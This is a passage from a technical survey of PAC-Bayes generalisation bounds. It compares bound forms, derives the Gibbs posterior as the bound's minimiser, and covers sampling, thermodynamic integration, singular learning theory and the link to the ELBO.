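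Catoni's bound with λ = n is the tightest of the four at q = 0. It is the loosest at q = 0.2 because it multiplies small empirical risks by about 1/(1 − e⁻¹) = 1.58. Even with unlimited data, when the KL and confidence terms vanish, it turns an empirical risk of 0.2 into a bound of 0.287. Lowering λ reduces this inflation but increases the weight of the KL and confidence terms. At q = 0 only those terms matter, so the best λ is infinite. At q = 0.2 the best λ is about 148. The binary-KL bound adapts to q without tuning, but its ln(2√n) term makes it looser than the best Catoni bound.

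The binary-KL bound improves on the square-root bound most when errors are rare. For p close to q, kl(q, p) is approximately (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)), where p(1 − p) is the variance of a 0–1 loss with mean p. Pinsker's inequality replaces this variance with its maximum, 1/4, which barely loosens the bound when p is near one half but loosens it a great deal when p is near zero. If q = 0, the binary-KL bound shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the square-root bound shrinks only as 1/√n.

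An explicit bound can also keep the variance. For q < p ≤ 1/2, the approximation lies below the binary KL, so replacing kl with it gives a quadratic inequality in p. In *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning*, Catoni compares a bound of this kind with his own at n = 1,000, an empirical risk of 0.2 and a KL divergence of 10. Both bound averages over training sets, so they contain no δ. His bound is below 0.2604 and the explicit one is just above 0.2622. The square-root bound would give 0.271.

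A cruder relaxation, kl(q, p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), leads to a bound by Thiemann and colleagues that many people use for training networks:

p ≤ q/(1 − γ/2) + B/(γ(1 − γ/2)), for all γ between 0 and 2 at once.

This bound is linear in both q and the KL divergence, which makes it convenient to minimise. The relaxation it uses is sharper than Pinsker's inequality only when p is below 1/4. In the example, with the best γ, the bound is 0.030 at q = 0, compared with 0.087 for the square-root bound. At q = 0.2 it is 0.294, which is worse than the square-root bound's 0.287.

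This explains two experimental results that seem to conflict. Alquier reports that Thiemann's bound was consistently the tightest in experiments by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues with neural networks on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. Lamb and colleagues found the opposite order for language-model judges. Thiemann's bound was looser than the λ-uniform Catoni bound by about 0.069 on average, while square-root bounds were looser than the Catoni bound by only about 0.015. Thiemann's bound can be looser than the square-root bound with the same B only if Thiemann's exceeds 1/4, so it must have been that high for at least some of the judges. Neither result shows that Thiemann's bound is tighter than the binary KL bound, which is at least as tight for any given ρ.

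### Bounds that use the variance

For 0–1 loss the mean determines the variance, so the binary KL already accounts for it. Other losses can have a high mean and a low variance. If a squared error between 0 and 1 is close to 0.2 on nearly every example, the binary KL still gives 0.275, the same bound as if one loss in five were 1 and the rest were 0.

Bernstein-type bounds use the variance directly. Chugg and colleagues assume that the k-th central moment of the loss is at most ½σ²k!c^(k−2) in absolute value for every k ≥ 2, where σ² is the variance. With a fixed sample size, and the same σ² and c for all predictors, their result becomes

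p ≤ q + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/λ + λσ²/(2n(1 − cλ/n)).

For losses between 0 and 1, c = 1/3 is always large enough. The last term replaces the λ/(8n) of the linear bound, where 1/8 is the value of σ²/2 at the largest possible variance. With the best λ, the last two terms add up to σ√(2A/n) + cA/n, where A = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ). If both predictors in the example have a variance of at most 0.001, the sum is 0.0038 + 0.0025, and the bound is 0.206 instead of 0.275.

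This calculation requires a limit on σ² that is known in advance, which is rare. Tolstikhin and Seldin therefore estimated the variance from the training data. *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality* (2019) writes their bound in the general form

p ≤ q + a√(V[KL(ρ‖π) + ε]/n) + b[KL(ρ‖π) + ε]/n,

where V is the ρ-average of the predictors' sample variances, ε is a confidence term, and a and b are constants. When V is close to zero, only the term proportional to 1/n remains. The estimate has a cost in the constants and in ε, so for rare 0–1 errors there is little reason to prefer this form to the binary KL.

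The variance matters more when we compare two classifiers. The excess loss, one classifier's loss minus the other's, can be −1, 0 or 1. Suppose the classifiers have the same loss on 98% of 500 examples and each is better on 1%. The average excess loss is 0, which becomes 0.5 after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, and the binary KL bound then allows for as much variance as a fair coin has. With B as in the two-predictor example, this limits the excess risk to 0.17. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) divides the excess loss into a part above and a part below a chosen value, and applies a separate binary-KL bound to each. Splitting at zero and giving each part half of δ lowers the limit to about 0.04.

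*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (2023) derives both kinds of bound from a single inequality, based on the wealth of a gambler who bets on the losses. If the assumed true risk is correct, the gambler is unlikely to become rich, so great wealth is evidence against it. One relaxation of the inequality gives Maurer's bound, up to a constant inside the logarithm, and another gives an empirical Bernstein bound. The unrelaxed inequality is at least as tight as either, but it is harder to use. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also object that it is not easy to interpret and does not directly help in choosing ρ.

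### How tight the generic theorem can be

Foong and colleagues showed that, for a fixed dataset, prior and ρ, no convex Δ gives a smaller value than the binary-KL bound without its ln(2√n) term. The best Catoni bound attains this limit. In the two-predictor example, the limit is 0.007, 0.140 and 0.251 for the three empirical risks, so Catoni's bound with λ = 148 reaches it at q = 0.2.

Nobody has proved that this limit is a valid bound for every ρ. To reach it with Catoni's bound, a learner would have to choose λ after seeing the data, which requires a union bound. Maurer had shown that I is at least √n for 0–1 losses when Δ is the binary KL, so removing the term would need a different kind of proof.

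Δ has to be chosen before the data arrive, so the best choice depends on which datasets are likely. Foong and colleagues represented Δ by a small neural network, constrained to be convex, and optimised the average bound for n = 30. When the possible outcomes were similar (an empirical risk of 2% with a KL divergence of 1, or 5% with 2), a single Catoni bound was nearly optimal. When they were very different (30% with 1, or 40% with 50), the binary KL gave a tighter average bound than any Catoni bound, and the learned Δ gave a tighter one than either.

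Foong and colleagues also optimised the prior and the learning algorithm in their comparison with test-set bounds. They generated 80,000 two-class tasks by thresholding random smooth functions, and used them to train neural networks that took a dataset as input and returned ρ. The networks could also use part of the dataset to construct the prior, in which case only the remaining examples counted towards the bound. They trained separate networks to produce classifiers for the test-set bounds, and used a further 1,024 tasks for evaluation, with δ = 0.1.

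At n = 30, the binary-KL bound was the loosest PAC-Bayes bound. This is unsurprising, since its ln(2√n) term is 2.4, larger than the ln(1/δ) term of 2.3, and it has no parameter to tune. Catoni's bound and the learned Δ gave nearly the same values as the theoretical limit, so a better Δ could hardly have tightened the bound. With 40% of the data used for the prior, both were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound, which is the binary-KL inequality for a single predictor with ln(1/δ)/m on the right, where m is the number of test examples. But the exact binomial test-set bound, with 12 examples for training and 18 for testing, was even tighter.

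The two test-set bounds differ considerably for such small samples. With one error on 18 test examples and δ = 0.1, the exact bound is 0.20 and Chernoff's is 0.24. Even if ρ = π, the generic theorem can at best reproduce Chernoff's bound, so no choice of Δ lets PAC-Bayes match the exact bound. Yet at the 40% split, the classifiers with the tightest guarantees had roughly double the true risk of the PAC-Bayes predictors, which had learned from all 30 examples.

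### What later work has changed

Hellström and Guedj (2023), in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, explain why the binary KL comes out best and extend the result to other kinds of loss. If the exponential moments of the loss are no larger than those of some reference distribution with the same mean, the optimal Δ is the Cramér function of that distribution, which describes how quickly large deviations of an average become improbable. For losses between 0 and 1, the reference is a biased coin and the Cramér function is the binary KL. For a Gaussian reference with variance σ², it is (p − q)²/(2σ²), which leads to a square-root bound. In the PAC-Bayes setting, these choices are optimal only up to a logarithmic term, so the question Foong and colleagues left open is still unresolved.

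Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, remove the ln(2√n) term in the special case where the learner selects one predictor from a finite set. They replace the KL divergence with other divergences, such as the Rényi divergence. With equal prior weights, the best of their bounds becomes kl(q, p) ≤ [ln M + ln(1/δ)]/n for M predictors. In a test with 50 linear classifiers and between 100 and 1,600 examples, it was tighter than the binary-KL bound throughout. But the weighted union bound, combined with Chernoff's, already gives this result. With unequal weights, their bound depends on the smallest prior weight, even if the learner selects a predictor with a much larger weight. Removing the ln(2√n) term for a learner that spreads ρ over many predictors is still an unsolved problem.

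The limit found by Foong and colleagues also assumes that the penalty is a KL divergence. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) shows that another divergence gives a bound in which, for large n and up to constants, KL(ρ‖π) is multiplied by the total variation distance between ρ and π. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that ρ and π give to any event, so it is at most 1. Suppose ρ equals π except that it moves 1% of its probability to a region where its density is e^10,000 times that of π. The KL divergence is about 100 nats and the total variation distance is about 0.01, so their product is only about 1. The bound improves little when ρ and π hardly overlap, because the distance is then close to 1. Large networks typically have this little overlap because each of their many weights moves a little during training.

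*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a family of power divergences and improves on an earlier bound of the same type. According to the paper, its bounds are not directly comparable with those that use the information density, which is the logarithm of a probability ratio before averaging. Different divergences can rank the same two posteriors differently, so neither bound is necessarily tighter in every case.

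No computable form is known to be tightest on every problem, so "the tightest bound" means the tightest for a given divergence, a given assumption about the losses, and a given choice of whether parameters are set before or after seeing the data. Someone who wants a certificate can compute several forms and report the smallest. The square-root bound, Thiemann's bound and the λ-uniform Catoni bound can be compared this way without splitting δ if they all follow from the same binary-KL inequality, because they hold whenever it does. Adding a bound with a separate proof, such as Catoni's with a fixed λ, requires splitting δ between the two proofs. An equal split adds ln 2 ≈ 0.7 nats to the ln(1/δ) term in each bound.

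For large networks, the choice between the binary KL and its relaxations affects the bound far more than the logarithmic terms do. With 60,000 examples, an empirical risk of 0.02 and a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, the binary-KL bound is 0.134 and the square-root bound is 0.224. Removing the ln(2√n) term would lower the binary-KL bound by only 0.0001.

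## The Gibbs posterior: the minimiser of the bound and how to sample from it

Once π, λ and δ are fixed, the learner can lower the linear bound only by choosing ρ to reduce E_ρ r + KL(ρ‖π)/λ. The minimum of this sum over all distributions ρ has an exact formula.

### The variational identity

The proof of the change-of-measure inequality contained the equation

KL(ρ‖π_h) = KL(ρ‖π) − E_ρ h + ln E_π exp(h),

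where π_h is π reweighted by exp(h). Take h = −λr, so that predictors with a low training loss gain weight. The reweighted distribution is then the Gibbs posterior,

G_λ(θ) = π(θ) exp(−λr(θ)) / Z, with Z = E_π exp(−λr).

This Z is a different average from the one in the proof of the linear bound. It contains no true risks, so the training data determine it. Dividing the equation by λ and rearranging gives

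E_ρ r + KL(ρ‖π)/λ = −(1/λ) ln Z + KL(ρ‖G_λ)/λ.

On the right, only the last term depends on ρ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if ρ = G_λ. The Gibbs posterior is therefore the unique minimiser, and the minimum is −(1/λ) ln Z. A distribution K nats away from the Gibbs posterior has a bound K/λ above this minimum.

In the earlier example of two predictors with training losses of 0 and 1/2 and equal prior weights, the Gibbs posterior at λ = 2 has weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The expected training loss plus KL(ρ‖π)/λ is then 0.190, compared with 0.250 for ρ = π and 0.347 for putting all the weight on the perfect predictor. The KL divergences of these two alternatives from the Gibbs posterior are 0.120 and 0.313 nats, and dividing each by λ gives exactly that alternative's excess over 0.190.

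Alquier shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of the Gibbs posterior is at most the smallest value that the linear bound takes over all ρ, so we can bound it by inserting any convenient ρ. With M predictors given equal prior weight, inserting a point mass on the one with the lowest training error shows that the Gibbs posterior has at least as good a guarantee as a learner who picks that predictor. That learner's choice doesn't depend on λ, but the Gibbs posterior does, so a poor λ can harm its predictions as well as loosen its bound.

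### What Z measures

Z is large if the prior gives reasonable weight to predictors that fit the training data. If a fraction w of the prior weight lies on predictors with a training loss of at most ε, then Z is at least w exp(−λε), and so

−(1/λ) ln Z ≤ ε + ln(1/w)/λ.

If λ = 1,000 and the prior puts a millionth of its weight on predictors with a loss of at most 0.02, the minimum is at most 0.034. The number of parameters does not appear in this inequality.

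As λ approaches 0, the Gibbs posterior approaches the prior, and −(1/λ) ln Z approaches the average training loss under the prior. As λ grows, the Gibbs posterior concentrates on the predictors with the lowest training loss, and −(1/λ) ln Z approaches that lowest loss. Very large values of λ still make the linear bound loose, because its term λC²/(8n) grows with λ.

The names "Gibbs" and "temperature" come from statistical physics. A physical system at temperature T settles into the distribution over its states that minimises the free energy, which is the average energy minus T times the entropy. Let the energy of θ be its total training loss n r(θ), let T = n/λ, and measure entropy relative to the prior by −KL(ρ‖π). The free energy is then n E_ρ r + T KL(ρ‖π), which is n times the sum in the variational identity, and its minimum is −T ln Z. At high temperatures (small λ) the entropy term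 dominates and ρ stays close to the prior, and as the temperature falls ρ concentrates on the predictors with the lowest training loss.

### Other bounds lead to the same family

The identity also applies to nonlinear bounds. Among all distributions with empirical risk q, the Gibbs posterior with that risk has the smallest KL divergence from π, because any other distribution would have a larger sum on the left of the identity. A bound that depends on ρ only through q and KL(ρ‖π), and increases with both, therefore has its minimum at a Gibbs posterior or at a limit of Gibbs posteriors as λ grows. The value of λ depends on the bound.

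For the binary-KL bound, setting the derivatives to zero gives

λ = n ln[ p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ],

where p is the value of the bound. In the earlier example with n = 500, q = 0.2 and p = 0.275, this is about 208, the same λ at which the best Catoni bound occurred. The formula does not give λ directly, because q and p depend on ρ, which depends on λ.

Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study a related rule, which minimises nH(q) + κ KL(ρ‖π). Here H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the binary entropy, and κ weights the KL term. The quantity nH(q) is roughly the length of a message that lists the training labels that the predictor gets wrong. If the prior's average training error is below one half, the minimiser is a Gibbs posterior with

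λ = (n/κ) ln((1 − q)/q),

where q is its own empirical risk. With κ = 1, an empirical risk of 0.1 corresponds to λ ≈ 2.2n and a risk of 0.01 to λ ≈ 4.6n.

This equation can have more than one solution, although Zhu and colleagues state that exactly one λ satisfies it. Several solutions are possible because a lower q requires a larger λ, which lowers q further. Let n = 100 and κ = 1, and suppose one predictor has a training error of 0.1 and a prior weight of exp(−30), while another has an error of 0.4 and the rest of the weight. Then λ ≈ 41, 99 and 220 all satisfy the equation. The objective is 67.3, 70.6 and 62.5 at these values, so only λ ≈ 220 gives the minimiser. The minimiser is a Gibbs posterior, as the theorem states, but applying the equation repeatedly from a small λ would lead to λ ≈ 41 instead.

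### Alternating between ρ and λ

Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, designed their bound so that a learner could minimise it over ρ and the trade-off parameter in turn. The previous section gave it as

p ≤ q/(1 − γ/2) + B/(γ(1 − γ/2)), with B = [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n,

for all γ between 0 and 2 at once. For a fixed γ, the best ρ is the Gibbs posterior with λ = γn. For a fixed ρ, the best γ is

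γ = 2 / (√(2q/B + 1) + 1).

Neither step can raise the bound, so alternating between them converges. Suppose two equally weighted predictors have training errors of 0.2 and 0.5, with n = 500 and δ = 0.05. Starting from γ = 1, the Gibbs posterior puts almost all its weight on the better predictor, and the bound is 0.430. The next step lowers γ to 0.32 (λ ≈ 160), and the bound falls to 0.294. The Gibbs posterior hardly changes at this new λ, so the procedure stops. The learner can report 0.294 without a grid of γ values because the bound holds for every γ simultaneously.

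The bound is convex in ρ for a fixed γ and convex in γ for a fixed ρ, but not jointly convex, so alternation may end in a local minimum. To study this, Thiemann and colleagues insert the Gibbs posterior into the bound, which leaves a function of γ alone:

[−ln Z + ln(2√n/δ)] / (nγ(1 − γ/2)), with Z evaluated at λ = γn.

They prove that it has a single minimum under either of two conditions, which must hold across the relevant range of γ. One requires λ² times the variance of the training loss under the Gibbs posterior to stay below 2KL(G_λ‖π) + ln(4n/δ²). This can fail if a small change in λ moves the posterior from one group of predictors to another. In all their experiments the function had a single minimum, even when the conditions failed.

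Those experiments kept ρ easy to compute by using a finite set of support vector machines, each trained on a small random subset of the data and validated on the rest. On several public datasets, weighting these weak classifiers by minimising the bound gave about the same accuracy as a single support vector machine tuned by cross-validation, with much less computation.

*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) adapts the method to a square-root bound for reinforcement learning. It uses the fact that √x is the minimum of x/(2λ) + λ/2 over λ > 0. For a fixed λ, the objective is then linear in the KL divergence and easier to optimise than the square root, and for a fixed ρ, the best λ has an explicit formula. Inserting the resulting ρ into the original square-root bound gives the final guarantee.

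### Generalised Bayes

Statisticians derived the Gibbs posterior differently. Bayes' rule needs a probability model for the data, but a researcher who only wants to learn a population's median may not have one. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) define the quantity of interest as the θ that minimises the expected value of a loss, such as |θ − x| for the median, and ask how a prior belief about θ should change after observing x.

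Their main requirement is coherence: updating on x₁ and then on x₂ must give the same result as updating on both at once, with their losses added together. They look for the new distribution by minimising a sum of two terms, the expected loss on the data and a divergence from the prior, and they prove that only the KL divergence satisfies coherence within a broad class of divergences. The result is

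ρ(θ) ∝ π(θ) exp(−w Σ loss(θ, xᵢ)),

which is the Gibbs posterior with λ = wn. With log loss and w = 1, it is Bayes' rule.

A different penalty shows why coherence is restrictive. Suppose we measure divergence by the π-average of (ρ/π − 1)². As long as the weights stay positive, the minimiser multiplies π by a factor that is linear in the loss. If we update on two observations in turn, we multiply two linear factors, and the result contains a term with the two losses multiplied together. If we update on both at once, we get a single factor that is linear in the sum of the losses, so the results differ. Exponential factors give the same result either way because exp(−a) exp(−b) = exp(−a − b).

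Coherence does not determine w. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to set it, one of which matches the expected loss from a single observation to the expected loss from the prior. For a squared loss, a normal prior and observations with variance σ², this method gives w = 1/(2σ²), the same weight as in Bayes' rule with normal noise. They see PAC-Bayes as complementary to their work but object that minimising an upper bound on risk does not by itself justify treating the result as a belief.

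In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) question whether a Gibbs posterior represents a belief. They prove that it equals an ordinary Bayesian posterior with the same prior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that does not depend on θ. The test is whether the sum of exp(−w · loss) over all possible observations is the same for every θ. The loss y²/(2σ²), with σ as the unknown parameter, fails because it lacks the ln σ term of a normal negative log-likelihood and so always decreases as σ grows.

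The 0–1 loss passes the test when it is applied to labels with the inputs held fixed. With two classes, one label has loss 0 and the other has loss 1, so exp(−λ · loss/n) sums over the labels to 1 + exp(−λ/n) for every classifier. The Gibbs posterior for 0–1 loss is therefore the Bayesian posterior for a model in which each label disagrees with the classifier with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ/n)). This probability is 0.27 at λ = n, regardless of how noisy the data are.

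For losses that fail the test, McAlinn and Takanashi interpret the Gibbs posterior as a randomised decision rule. A decision-maker who cares only about expected loss would put all the weight on the best θ, so spreading the weight requires a further preference for staying near π. They derive the KL penalty from the requirement that unrelated subproblems have unrelated solutions. They also warn against reading Z as evidence for a model. Adding 0.1 to every loss leaves the Gibbs posterior unchanged, but at λ = 100 it divides Z by exp(10), about 22,000. PAC-Bayes avoids both difficulties because its posterior need not express a belief, and adding a constant to the loss raises the true risk and the bound by the same amount.

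### Sampling from the Gibbs posterior

With a finite set of predictors, we can compute the normalising constant Z by summing. For a neural network, Z is an integral over perhaps millions of weights, and no formula for it exists. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods can still draw approximate samples, because they use only ratios of the density or gradients of its logarithm, and Z cancels from both.

Langevin methods add noise to gradient descent. With a normal prior of mean zero and standard deviation σ, one step of size η is

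θ_new = θ − η∇r(θ) − ηθ/(λσ²) + √(2η/λ) ξ,

where ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The first two changes move θ towards a lower training loss and towards the prior's centre, and the noise keeps it from settling at a minimum. As λ grows, the noise and the pull of the prior vanish, which leaves ordinary gradient descent. Because the steps have a finite size, the chain settles into a distribution slightly different from the Gibbs posterior. An accept-or-reject test after each step removes this bias. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) instead omits the test and estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, which is faster but less exact.

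Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats θ as the position of a moving particle. It gives the particle a random momentum, follows its path for many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point. Successive samples can lie further apart than those of a Langevin chain, but each sample takes many gradient evaluations. Both methods need a loss with a useful gradient, so people usually sample with a smooth loss such as bounded cross-entropy, a log loss with an upper limit. They can still compute a bound for the 0–1 loss from the same samples, but the ρ they sampled from does not exactly minimise that bound.

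A sampler fully minimises the bound only if its distribution matches the Gibbs posterior G_λ. If the chain's distribution is ν, the identity gives the excess over the minimum as KL(ν‖G_λ)/λ. If the Gibbs posterior has two identical, well-separated halves and the chain finds only one, the divergence is just ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Small errors in many dimensions can add up to far more. If the target were normal with 400,000 independent weights, and the chain's standard deviation were 10% too large for each, the divergence would be about 3,900 nats.

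The KL divergence in the bound also has to be that of ν and not of the ideal target. Rearranging the identity gives

KL(ν‖π) = KL(ν‖G_λ) − λE_ν r − ln Z.

We can estimate E_ν r from the samples. The other two terms are harder to estimate because we have no formula for the density of ν or for Z.

One argument avoids both terms. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, take it from Harel and colleagues and compare it to the second law of thermodynamics. If a chain leaves the Gibbs posterior unchanged, then its divergence from that distribution cannot increase over time. A chain that starts from the prior therefore always has KL(ν‖G_λ) ≤ KL(π‖G_λ) = λE_π r + ln Z. Substituting this above cancels ln Z and leaves

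KL(ν‖π) ≤ λ(E_π r − E_ν r).

This holds throughout training, even before the chain has converged. But if the prior's average error is 1/2 and the chain reaches zero training error, the limit is λ/2 nats. At λ = 2n, the binary-KL bound is above 0.63, which is worse than guessing between two classes. The result would also be the same for random labels, so it cannot explain why a network that fits real labels perfectly also predicts well.

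### Estimating ln Z by thermodynamic integration

Differentiating −ln Z with respect to λ gives the mean training loss of the Gibbs posterior, E_{G_λ} r. At λ = 0, Z is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Integrating from there gives

−ln Z = ∫₀^λ E_{G_t} r dt,

which physicists call thermodynamic integration. It replaces one intractable integral over the parameter space with an area under a curve. To estimate the area, we run a sampler at several values of t between 0 and λ, record the mean training loss at each, and add up the results. The KL divergence of the Gibbs posterior from the prior is this area minus λE_{G_λ} r, so it equals the area between the curve and its final height.

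The curve never rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the training loss under G_t. Multiplying the loss at the start of each interval by the interval's length and adding the results therefore never underestimates the area, so the error can only loosen the bound. For the two-predictor example at λ = 2, the true area is 0.380, and this sum gives 0.439 with two intervals and 0.391 with ten. The trapezium rule is usually closer, but it is certain to overestimate only where the curve is convex. Either method is safe only if the recorded losses are not too low, which again depends on how well the sampler has converged.

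Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, used this method to estimate how much looser the bound becomes when ρ is restricted to normal distributions with independent weights, the usual choice for neural networks. They trained small networks on three versions of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits: odd against even digits, images shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, and the full ten-class task. The prior did not depend on the data, and λ was equal to n. For each configuration they ran four Hamiltonian chains of 5,000 samples. With 60,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the binary-KL bounds on the error rate were as follows.

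| Task | Independent normal weights | Gibbs, thinned samples | Gibbs, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 0.164 | 0.108 | 0.118 |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.238 | 0.186 | 0.192 |
| Full MNIST | 0.207 | 0.176 | 0.188 |

On the odd-or-even task, the Gibbs posterior had nearly twice the KL divergence per example of the normal distribution (0.0195 against 0.0105), but its lower training error (4.0% against 9.6%) more than outweighed this in the bound. The normal distribution was closer to the prior than was best for the bound.

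These numbers are estimates, not certificates. The column for thinned samples is computed from widely spaced samples treated as independent, although thinning at best makes them uncorrelated. The conservative column needs a weaker assumption, roughly that the chain is not much further from the Gibbs posterior than the fitted normal distribution is. Ujváry and colleagues report good convergence diagnostics but acknowledge that nobody can fully verify such assumptions for a Markov chain. The gap may also overstate the effect of restricting the posterior to normal distributions, since training may not have found the best one.

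### Training errors at high temperature and test errors at low temperature

Maurer and colleagues use the same area to study networks large enough to fit random labels. At low temperatures, the training error is close to zero for both real and random labels, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. At higher temperatures, the error falls quickly with real labels as λ increases, but slowly with random ones. Much more of the prior weight lies on networks that fit the real labels reasonably well, whereas the settings that memorise random labels are rare, and noise makes them hard for the sampler to find.

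The area under the curve turns this difference into a bound. If a network drawn from the Gibbs posterior at λ has zero training error, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true risk is at most

2(A + ln(2√n/δ))/n,

where A is the area from 0 to λ. With n = 8,000 and δ = 0.01, an area of 400 nats gives a bound of 0.10, while 2,000 nats gives 0.50. The bound can remain informative at λ > n, where limits proportional to λ/n become vacuous. If the curve has reached zero, increasing λ further adds nothing to the area.

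In the experiments, fully connected networks learned to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on MNIST and animals from vehicles on CIFAR-10. Training used 8,000 examples and SGLD, with λ up to 64,000. On MNIST with true labels, the training error fell from 0.5 to 0.17 at λ = 500 and to 0.1 at λ = 1,000. On CIFAR-10 it fell more slowly, and the network later overfitted more. With random labels, the training error eventually reached about 0.1 or less on both datasets, but the computed bound stayed above 0.5, the true error for such labels. With true labels, the computed bound was slightly above the test error.

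These values depend on a heuristic calibration step. Known convergence guarantees for Langevin methods would require step sizes of around 10⁻⁷ for the smallest network, even under optimistic assumptions about unknown constants, but the experiments used 0.005 or 0.01. Maurer and colleagues therefore also train on random labels and compute the area for those labels. They find the smallest factor by which they can multiply this area and still get a bound of at least 0.5 at every temperature, then multiply the area for true labels by the same factor. The factor was 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10.

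Calibration assumes that sampling errors distort both areas in the same proportion. Maurer and colleagues sketch a justification for linear regression at low temperatures. They extend it to generalised linear models and to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which very wide networks train almost like linear models, if a known bound on the sampler's error is sharp. For the networks they trained, the support is empirical, as the calibrated bound was above the test error in every case. Calibration also assumes that the PAC-Bayes bound is tight for random labels. A valid bound shows only that the KL divergence is large enough to allow an error of one half, and the true divergence could be larger. Since both factors are below 1, calibration lowers the reported bounds. The calibrated values predict test error well in these experiments without using test data, but they are not guaranteed to bound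 it at the stated confidence.

The same caution applies to a comparison on the full ten-class MNIST task. For a fully connected network, the calibrated value was 0.247, with a test error of 3.4%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' best certificate for the same architecture with a data-independent prior was 0.316, with a test error of 9.2%. For a convolutional network, the gap was smaller: the calibrated value was 0.203 and the certificate was 0.217. Their certificates do not rely on the calibration assumption.

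### Effective dimension instead of parameter count

−ln Z grows with n at a rate that depends on the shape of the region of good predictors. Alquier works out a standard case with d parameters, a normal prior and a loss that changes smoothly with θ. He compares the Gibbs posterior with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 1/√n times that of the prior. Shrinking the standard deviation by a factor of √n in each of the d directions adds about (d/2) ln n to the KL divergence. For a network with millions of weights and fewer examples than weights, this term alone makes the bound vacuous.

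The calculation assumes that θ has to be precise in every direction in parameter space, but many directions in a neural network do not change its predictions. If a hidden unit has an outgoing weight of zero, for example, its incoming weights have no effect. For such models, Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces d/2 with the real log canonical threshold, written μ here. Up to logarithmic factors, the prior probability of parameters whose true risk is within ε of the best shrinks like ε^μ as ε approaches zero.

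Two examples with parameters a and b, each uniform between −1 and 1, show the difference. If the excess risk is a² + b², both parameters have to be near zero for it to be small, and μ = d/2 = 1. If it is (ab)², only one of them has to be near zero, and μ = 1/2. With ε = 0.0001, the prior probability that the excess risk is at most ε is about 0.00008 in the first example and 0.056 in the second.

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, put this quantity into a bound that holds for finite n. They assume that the variation of the excess loss shrinks in proportion to the excess risk, a Bernstein-type condition. For λ = ωn with a sufficiently small constant ω, the Gibbs posterior's excess risk over the best θ is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

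K [μ ln n + ln(2/δ) + c] / n,

where K depends on ω and the loss, and c does not depend on n. The proof uses the Bernstein condition in both directions, to replace the true risk with the empirical risk and then the empirical risk with the true risk. This leaves the prior average of an exponential of the true risk, to which Watanabe's theory applies directly.

The first application is matrix completion, which fills in a large table from a few noisy entries, such as users' ratings of products. Suppose the table has 1,000 rows, 50 columns and a true rank of 2, and the model writes it as a product of two matrices with inner dimension 10. The model then has 10,500 parameters. Half that number is 5,250, while Wang and Yang's formula gives μ = 1,240.

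For neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the paper combines its theorem with an existing upper limit on μ. If a smaller ReLU network generates the data, apart from noise, μ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest such network. For example, if that network has ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, it has 61 parameters, so μ is at most 30.5, even if the trained network has 1,000 hidden units and 12,001 parameters.

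These results explain how a model with many parameters can behave like a much smaller one, but a learner cannot compute the bound from the data, because the threshold μ depends on the unknown truth, such as the rank of the complete table. The constant c may also be large. In matrix completion it can grow with the square of the inner dimension times the sum of the table's sides, with an additional logarithmic factor. In the example, this product is 105,000 before the logarithmic factor, while μ ln n is about 14,000 with 100,000 observations.

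The condition on ω also limits the temperature. For regression with predictions between −1 and 1 and normal noise of variance 1, the theorem requires λ below n/18, whereas Bayes' rule corresponds to λ = n/2. The theorem therefore covers only posteriors whose temperature is at least nine times that of the Bayesian posterior. Maurer and colleagues studied networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, at temperatures far below this range.

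## The ELBO as a PAC-Bayes objective

Sampling from the Gibbs posterior is slow for a large network, and its KL divergence from the prior is hard to estimate. Variational inference avoids both problems by choosing ρ from a family of distributions with an explicit formula, such as normal distributions, and adjusting its parameters by gradient descent. Bayesian statisticians use it to approximate posteriors they cannot compute, by maximising the ELBO. For log loss, the ELBO is the linear PAC-Bayes bound with its sign reversed, apart from a scale factor and terms that do not depend on ρ.

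### Deriving the ELBO

Write p(S|θ) for the likelihood of θ on the training data S, and p(S) for the marginal likelihood. If ρ has a positive density, we can rewrite p(S) as an average over ρ:

ln p(S) = ln E_ρ[ p(S|θ) π(θ)/ρ(θ) ].

The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality, moving it inside the average can only lower the value:

ln p(S) ≥ E_ρ ln p(S|θ) − KL(ρ‖π).

The right-hand side is the ELBO, a lower bound on the logarithm of the evidence p(S).

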